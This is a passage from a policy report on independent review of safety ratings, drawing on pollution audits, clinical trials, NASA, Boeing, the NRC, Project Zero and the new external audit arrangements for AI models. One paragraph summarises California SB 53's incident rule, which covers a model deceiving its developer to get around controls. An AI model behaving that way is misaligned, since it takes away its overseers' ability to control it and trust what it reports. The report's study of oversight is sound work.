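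Rating agencies also face pressure when investors pay them, because someone who already owns a bond would like it to be rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) concludes that clients' preferences are likely to bias these ratings, although sophisticated investors who scrutinise the rated company can counteract this. Changing who pays may therefore only change whose wishes the rater has to resist. In Gujarat, by contrast, the money came from a pool that had no stake in any factory's result.

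Giving ratings to a separate team inside the same organisation may also help. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who compared how two teams at one rating agency judged complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so the difference probably came from their jobs.

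### Blinded assessors and expert committees in medicine

In a clinical trial, the assessors who judge whether each patient got better are "blinded" if they don't know who received the new treatment. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues published a study of trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcomes. A later review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, gives the ratio of odds ratios for outcomes that depend on judgement as 0.64, which means that unblinded assessors made treatments look better than blinded assessors did.

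That ratio compares the treatment effects that the two kinds of assessor found, and 1 would mean no difference. If a treatment did nothing and half of all patients did badly with or without it, a bias of 0.64 would make it appear that only 39 of every 100 treated patients did badly. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the true bias could be much larger or very small.

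A 2016 Cochrane review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues seems to suggest otherwise. It concerned adjudication committees, groups of outside experts who reassess the outcomes that doctors at each hospital recorded. According to *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data alone*, the review covered 47 trials and found that the committees' judgements gave the same treatment effects as the on-site doctors' judgements.

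Both findings can hold, because a committee can only remove a bias that exists. In many large drug trials, the hospital doctors don't know who received the drug either, so their mistakes fall about equally on both groups. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* describes a stroke trial of this kind, in which 4,881 patients received aspirin with either a second drug or a placebo. Independent adjudication barely changed the results, and the paper suggests that committees add little when blinding is good and the local assessors are properly trained.

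Committees also work from what the hospitals give them. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* explains that local investigators assess the patient first, then send all or part of their evidence, such as brain scans, to the central experts. If a doctor never records a possible stroke, the committee has nothing to reassess. Central assessors may also make more mistakes than the people on site. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* points out that they improve a trial only if they make fewer, and that researchers often don't know which group makes fewer.

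The evidence for blinding is also mixed. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that blinding the assessors made no difference on average to the harms they recorded, even for harms that depended on judgement. This makes it harder to apply the 2012 result to safety findings, which are about harm. But the study compared different trials, which may differ in many ways besides blinding. Having blinded and unblinded assessors judge outcomes within the same trial removes those differences. A meta-analysis of three studies of that kind, in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concluded that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate the benefits of treatment.

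A new severity owner should therefore make the most difference where the old one had a stake in the rating and the finding called for judgement. Moving ratings from one disinterested engineer to another will probably achieve little. The research on blinding also suggests that a severity owner could sometimes rate findings better with less information. The pump company could send the double-dose report to an engineer who has the code and the test logs but doesn't know the release date or which ratings would block the release.

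### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to take ratings away from the people responsible for the schedule. In 2003 it recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for a programme's costs or dates. Only this authority could grant waivers from technical requirements, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Under that arrangement, the shuttle programme could not have decided by itself to call the foam loss on STS-112 an "action".

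NASA set up such an authority, but reorganised it in 2006 so that engineers and directors at its field centres exercised much of it. They could still reach the agency's leaders without going through the programmes they checked.

Before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both registered a "no-go" because foam might break off some smaller ramps on the fuel tank, a hazard rated probable and catastrophic. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station until another craft picked them up. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that this protected the crew, though not the shuttle, and did not appeal.

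The shuttle returned safely, but that is almost no evidence of who was right. Still, nobody lowered the rating to make the launch possible, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk and why. That was a large improvement on the Challenger launch, when the programme manager in Houston had never heard of the launch constraint or its six waivers.

Starliner is a less encouraging case. NASA still had technical authorities for engineering and safety when it accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight and left the mishap undeclared. The safety office would have run the investigation only if somebody had declared a mishap, so its power depended on a label that other people could withhold. The Columbia board had tried to prevent this by giving the independent body authority over labels as well as waivers. A severity owner has much less power than they appear to have on the organisation chart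 if they can act only after someone else has called a finding serious.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The Boeing employees who approve work for the FAA can see internal documents that a government engineer might never know to request. At least four of them handled the papers on the test pilot's slow reaction. But these employees all depended on Boeing for pay and promotion.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later made public, 39 percent of responding employees with FAA authority said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show that pressure changed any particular approval. But a rater who is afraid to report pressure is also likely to hesitate to give a rating that would cause trouble.

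Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people whom makers of large airliners choose for this role. The law also gives those people FAA advisers and allows fines for managers who interfere with their work, but the company still pays their salaries.

The law also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But although Congress had changed who approved the appointments, the panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decided who would be furloughed.

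Moving all the work to the FAA would remove that weakness, but the people assigning the ratings would know less about the design. When the agency's own engineers judged the 737 MAX, they had a summary of the hazard assessment and an outdated understanding of MCAS. An independent rater without access to the design would have done no better. The law tries to combine the employee's knowledge with the agency's protection, but no one has yet measured whether it has made ratings more accurate.

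### The nuclear regulator's colours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closest of these bodies to having full control over severity ratings. Its inspectors work at the power plants every day, and its staff give each significant finding a colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red.

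Plant operators pay for most of this through fees, much as the factories in Gujarat paid for their own audits under the old system. But the operators cannot choose another regulator or withhold the money if they dislike a rating.

Operators can object, though, if the NRC proposes a rating of white or worse. The NRC sends the operator a preliminary rating, and the operator can reply in writing or ask for a formal conference before the rating becomes final. A green rating does not get the same review, so the re-review is one-sided, like the FDA's for drug factories.

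The NRC sometimes lowers a rating after an operator objects. In March 2013 a temporary crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One and dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons, killing one worker. The NRC's preliminary rating was red for the first reactor and yellow for the second. After a conference with the operator, it lowered the first to yellow and left the second unchanged. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, the operator disputed a finding about flood protection, but the NRC still issued it as yellow in 2010. By the time the Missouri River surrounded the plant the following summer, the operator had strengthened its flood defences.

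Fort Calhoun became well known because of the flood, so it is a poor guide to how the NRC usually handles objections, and two cases are too few to establish a rate. It would be more useful to know how often preliminary ratings fall after operators object, and why. The NRC publishes its preliminary and final letters for most findings, so outsiders can compare the two. For factories, the FDA usually lets the public see only the final class. Even a high rate would need careful interpretation, since an operator may know about a backup pump that the inspector missed.

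### The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The first deadlines came in December. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised to appoint an outside auditor and an internal team for model safety before the end of 2026. They also said they would aim for an independent committee of each company's board to review its compliance by the end of January.

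Each company will hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor who starts in December could still be writing when the company releases its next model.

Some auditors are themselves worried about the arrangement. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) alleges a "giant loophole" in the deal, under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules to stop careless competitors from undercutting auditors who do the work properly. Established firms are not neutral, because strict rules would bring them business. But undercutting did happen in Gujarat, where the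 usual price of an audit was too low to pay for the measurements.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Those firms are also chosen and paid by the companies they audit, which makes the comparison less reassuring. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a separate body in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies and punish bad work. The country did not require companies to rotate auditors, though three former heads of the securities regulator had supported doing so. Rotation alone may not have achieved much, since Gujarat already had it.

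| Who reviews | Who appoints and pays | What they can see | What they can do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Random assignment; a central pool | Emissions on scheduled visits | Report | The regulator |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Boeing, with FAA approval since the 2020 law | Internal design documents | Approve work or refuse | The FAA |
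| NRC staff | The government, through compulsory fees | The plant, every day | Set the rating; the NRC can order a shutdown | The NRC |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The AI company | What the company agrees to show | Monitor and report | The AI company |
| Evaluators under the EU code | The AI company | The model, with enough access to test it | Test and report | The AI company, subject to the European Commission |

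The accord could borrow from Gujarat without a new law if the six companies paid into a common fund and someone outside them assigned the auditors and set the fees. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could run the fund, but this would provide much less independence if the companies also chose its leaders.

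Random assignment needs several auditors who can do the job. Gujarat had dozens of firms certified to take a standard set of measurements, but few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Their independence is also disputed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Such an evaluator may be under no pressure to please a developer, but could lean towards finding danger. Investors who paid for bond ratings raised a similar problem. This risk of bias is a reason to have evaluators with different backgrounds check one another's work.

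Repeat checks would be easier to arrange. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. If the auditor had misreported five results, the second evaluator would have a 67 percent chance of rerunning at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5). AI test scores vary from run to run, so the evaluator would need to run each test enough times to tell a false report from random variation. Rerunning tests would not show whether the company set its threshold in the right place.

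An honest auditor with full access may still lack a good test. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. As with the medical committees, outside experts improve a judgement only if they make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. The developer's own staff may know the model best but also have the most to gain from its release. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest a partial answer, because METR worked with internal data but wrote its own conclusions.

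The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on paper. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to test their most capable models themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it searched early enough but couldn't find suitable evaluators, or if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

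The second exception is sensible, since a small update doesn't need a full new review. But the company first judges whether its model qualifies, so it can influence whether outsiders test the model at all. Boeing's employees took advantage of a similar choice when they presented MCAS as an addition to an older system.

Signatories also decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The evaluators can't block a release, but under the AI Act the European Commission can appoint its own experts to examine a model and can have a dangerous one restricted or withdrawn. That is closer to Gujarat, where the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could close the factory. Under the White House accord, the auditor's warning would go to the company, whose leaders might already have heard it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security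 of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

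## Which other safeguards limit unjustified downgrades?

If an auditor's warning goes only to the company, the company can ignore it without anyone else knowing. Security researchers had similar trouble with software makers, and some now set a date on which they will publish a flaw, whatever the maker decides. Apart from independent severity owners, this safeguard has the most data behind it.

### Publication on a fixed date

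Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It sends the maker a full description of each flaw, and for most of its history it gave the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker missed the deadline, the team published the details.

Calling the flaw minor or postponing the repair to the next version doesn't change the publication date. If the maker refuses to repair the flaw, Project Zero (2019) publishes at once, because a bug that isn't a security problem needs no secrecy. So a maker gains little by reclassifying the finding or changing its disposition. Publication doesn't guarantee a repair, though. Microsoft kept its position on the single sign-on weakness after CyberArk published it.

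Before they joined Project Zero, its researchers had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. Under the deadline, most have arrived on time:

| When Project Zero reported the flaws | Flaws counted | Repaired within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2015 | 154 | 85% |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | About 65% |
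| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% |

The first row, from Google (2015), leaves out flaws not yet repaired. Google also reported a better figure, 95 percent, for 73 flaws it had filed and seen repaired since 1 October 2014. But a flaw filed after mid-November could not yet have taken more than 90 days, so that figure was bound to be high.

The last two rows come from the team's public trackers, *reporting transparency 2025* and *reporting transparency*. By 3 November, makers had repaired 57 flaws from 2026, and only three of those repairs took more than 90 days. But 17 of the 57 flaws were too recent to have missed the 90-day deadline, and six others were overdue and still unrepaired. If we exclude the 17 and include the six, makers missed the deadline for nine of 46 flaws.

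The change from "over six months" to "usually within 90 days" is before-and-after evidence from the team that made the rule, with no comparison group. Makers may also have sped up repairs of flaws reported by Project Zero by delaying repairs of flaws reported by others, which the team acknowledges some have done. Schoen (2022) reported that the average repair time fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so it can't explain that fall by itself, and the products the team examined also changed over that period.

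In 2020 the team tried publishing on day 90 even if the maker had finished the repair much earlier, hoping that makers would work faster and users would have more time to install the repair. According to Willis (2021), the team saw no significant change in how long repairs took. Makers seem to have worked to the deadline despite the incentive to finish early. The team then began to wait 30 days after a timely repair before publishing.

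*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), a study from outside Google, found that public disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A vendor with a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day would release one within 90 days about 60 percent of the time. At 2.5 percent a day, that rises to about 90 percent. The flaws were not randomly assigned to be published or kept secret, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The data are also old, dating from 2001 to 2003 according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted them.

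### Earlier notice and the risk to users

In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce each finding within about a week of reporting it to the maker. Willis (2025) explained that the notice would name the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but give no technical details. The team wanted to alert companies that build the faulty software into their own products, which often pass on fixes late. The notice also makes it hard for a maker to act as though no one had reported the finding.

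The team's trackers can't yet show whether early notice protects users sooner. For 46 of the 57 repaired flaws in the 2026 list, the date the first user's device received the repair is "unknown". On-time shares have been lower since mid-2025, but the numbers are small and the mix of products has changed, so the drop doesn't show that the notices slowed anyone down.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) objected that Google is not neutral, since it benefits when customers lose confidence in a competitor's product. The reader added that about half of the flaws then listed were in Google's products, and that holding Google to the same standard was critical to Project Zero's credibility. Later, on 3 November, five of the six overdue flaws on the team's list were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and two of those were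 more than 230 days old.

The more serious objection is that publication can reveal a flaw to attackers before users have a fix. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that became fully public with others whose details were restricted. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once.

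Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks on average than flaws without one. Patching a previously unknown flaw led to a burst of attacks, probably because attackers could compare the old and new versions of the software. Some of the danger blamed on publishing flaws early may therefore come from the patch, which the software's maker has to release anyway.

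Project Zero argues that the few flaws it publishes before they are fixed make little difference to attackers, because a typical report covers one part of an attack and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. The team also says that a fix usually follows soon after a missed deadline. That is less reassuring for Pixel owners, who had been waiting more than seven months for some fixes.

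The team changed its rule again on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. She explained that AI has made flaws easier for attackers to find and lets them work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. AI also helps her team find several flaws a week in products where the team used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one.

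Under the new rule, neither the severity rating nor the disposition affects the date. Silvanovich argues that severity changes how much an attack would hurt users but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. The team will still record whether makers have repaired each flaw, but will not use that record to decide anything. She allows a few exceptions, including flaws that attackers are already using and rare hardware cases. By July 2025, the team had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 flaws.

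Vendors warned that an abrupt change could expose users while companies were still improving their patching processes. They also feared that companies would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more severe ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they were bound to miss. Project Zero therefore introduced the shorter deadlines gradually. Nobody yet knows how many vendors will be able to meet a 30-day deadline.

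Three days later, Anthropic shortened its deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software, but made them depend on severity. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives makers 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027, so a lower rating can give a maker 15 extra days. A deadline also restrains makers only if the researcher keeps to it, and Anthropic admitted that it had not published some serious flaws after its existing 90-day deadline had passed. It gave their maintainers another 30 days.

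Curl went further in October 2026, when it asked people to post reports of low- and medium-severity flaws on its public tracker. Bressers (2026) reported this with approval in *Dear Open Source Developers*. If curl's team wrongly lowers a rating, outsiders can now see the mistake, but so can attackers.

An outside evaluator could use a similar deadline for AI models by agreeing to publish its results a fixed number of days after giving them to the developer. Publishing the details of a weapons test might help a criminal, but a notice in the 2025 style, without those details, would still reveal that a finding existed and when the developer received it. A developer could avoid this disclosure by choosing evaluators who don't insist on a deadline.

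### Rules inside the organisation

**Fixing criteria before testing** makes it harder to change a criterion to excuse a failure. Staff write down the pass mark, the number of runs and the grounds for discarding a run before they see any results. Medicine has before-and-after data on a similar rule. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large, government-funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things about the trials may have changed too, but the drop is very large. A company can evade the rule by choosing a vague criterion or by formally revising it just before launch. If a revision applied only to the next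 model, the company would have to ask openly for a waiver for the current one.

**A record of each downgrade** lists the old and new ratings, the new evidence and the approver's name. It makes it harder to quietly lower the consequence, likelihood or category, and it lets an outsider compare the evidence with the conclusion. After Challenger, the presidential commission recommended that NASA set a policy for imposing and removing launch constraints, and record its flight readiness reviews. Staff can still fill in the record with stock phrases. The record also misses a rating that nobody changes, such as Boeing's for MCAS, so a significant design change should require someone to sign the old rating again.

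**Waivers can expire** on a set date or after a set number of launches, so that the finding blocks launch again unless someone renews the waiver. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 3,233 waivers for the shuttle's most critical parts and found that more than 36 percent of them had gone ten years without review. An expiry date would have forced those reviews, but they might not have been careful. Lawrence Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint separately for six flights in a row. Renewal is more likely to be a real decision if it requires new evidence or approval from someone more senior.

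**Re-review of cleared findings.** Someone outside the team draws a random sample of findings that no longer block the launch and has them judged again. This can expose a wrong rating whatever its cause, as long as someone recorded the finding. In the earlier example, where 4 of the 148 findings a company had cleared were dangerous, a sample of 30 would have a 60 percent chance of including at least one of the four. It would miss most of the dangerous findings, but staff who knew that someone might recheck their decisions would have a reason to be careful. The best evidence comes from the repeat readings in Gujarat, although the researchers tested them together with other changes. A company could evade the rule by giving the second reviewer only the first reviewer's summary.

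### Declaring incidents automatically

When a rule automatically declares an incident after a measurable event, managers have less room to avoid opening a finding or to give it a milder label. After the Starliner mission, NASA's safety panel recommended declaring incidents promptly. The mission's length could have been one trigger, since NASA had planned a flight of 8 to 14 days and it lasted 93.

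California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher, so it could argue that an alarming event in which nobody was hurt doesn't count.

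The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Both laws mainly address harm that has already happened. Neither requires a developer to report every test result it downgrades before a launch.

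### Protecting people who disagree

NASA lets staff file a formal dissent against a decision they think is contrary to the agency's interests. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the process at one NASA centre. Before someone decides, the two sides agree on what the dispute is about, and each sets out the risks as it sees them. Dissenters who lose can appeal level by level, up to the agency's administrator, and NASA forbids retribution against dissenters.

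A dissent process could stop any kind of unjustified downgrade, but only if somebody notices it and is willing to object. Dissenters are also expected to bring data and a well-supported argument. Roger Boisjoly had no such data the night before Challenger's launch, so a dissent process helps more if the burden of proof stays with the people who want to launch.

NASA does not appear to publish how many people file dissents or how many succeed. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, mentions "numerous examples" in which dissent led to improvements. Hyde and colleagues name three cases without giving their outcomes. In 2018 NASA's managers decided that the process needed improving (NASA, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a watchdog group's report on dissent channels at six federal agencies, including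 NASA, found few public successes. It also found many employees who feared retaliation or thought the channels a waste of time, though some who had used them reported no retaliation. Successes may be under-reported, since managers can correct a decision without publicizing it.

In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees also used the term "formal dissent" for a public protest, a letter to the agency's interim head opposing rapid changes ordered by the White House. Flying magazine reported that the administration dismissed their concerns. The letter was about policy, so the response to it is weak evidence of how NASA treats an engineer who disputes a rating.

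SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response.

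The list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells METR that a rating is too low may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, although other employment laws could apply. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of the reports received, which should provide the kind of figures that NASA's process lacks.

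In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees can report inside the company or go directly to an authority. They can also go public in some circumstances, such as when the authority doesn't take appropriate action within the legal time limit. But the directive protects reports of breaches, so it may not cover an employee who reports a badly mistaken rating that breaks no law.

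### What strict gates cost

Each of these rules can delay a safe product and take time from people who would otherwise be fixing faults. Bressers describes open-source projects as drowning in vulnerability reports, and each signed downgrade or renewed waiver adds more work.

Ratings can also become inflated. If reviewers have to sign a statement to lower a rating but not to keep it, the cautious choice is to keep it. Eventually, so many findings are rated "critical" that the rating no longer helps anyone decide what to repair first. Requiring reviewers to justify increases too would remove some of this bias, but it would also discourage people from reporting new dangers.

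The most harmful effect of a stricter gate may be that staff stop recording some findings. Staff who know a written finding will stop the launch can mention it in conversation instead, as the tester at the pump company did in one version of the example. Suppose a simple gate blocks 90 percent of dangerous findings, and a stricter one blocks 97.2 percent of those that staff record. If the stricter gate leads staff to stop recording more than about 7 percent of dangerous findings, it blocks fewer than the simple gate did (0.972 × 0.93 ≈ 0.90). The company's statistics would still show an improvement, because they leave out unrecorded findings.

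A company can reduce this problem by letting anyone record a finding without rating it, and by ensuring that a finding doesn't automatically hold the launch before somebody has looked at it. It can also compare its records with customer complaints and test logs to find what staff left out.

The safeguards below are listed from strongest to weakest evidence. No controlled study has tested any of them in a launch review, so even the case for the first depends on a comparison with another field.

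| Safeguard | Type of evidence | Where the evidence comes from | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-review of a random sample | Controlled study | Gujarat's pollution audits, combined with other changes | Give the second reviewer only a summary |
| Outside disclosure on a fixed date | Before-and-after data, plus a comparison of published and secret flaws | Software security | Obtain extensions, or ignore the publicity |
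| Criteria fixed before testing | Before-and-after data | Trials of heart treatments | Revise the criterion before launch |
| Automatic declaration of incidents | Investigators' recommendation | NASA's safety panel, after Starliner | Define incidents narrowly |
| Signed record of each downgrade | Investigators' recommendation | The Challenger commission, on launch constraints | Use stock reasons |
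| Waivers that expire | Argument alone | The Columbia board's count shows the problem, not that expiry solves it | Renew them routinely |
| Protected dissent | Argument alone | Individual cases, with no published success rate | Make the dissenter prove the danger |
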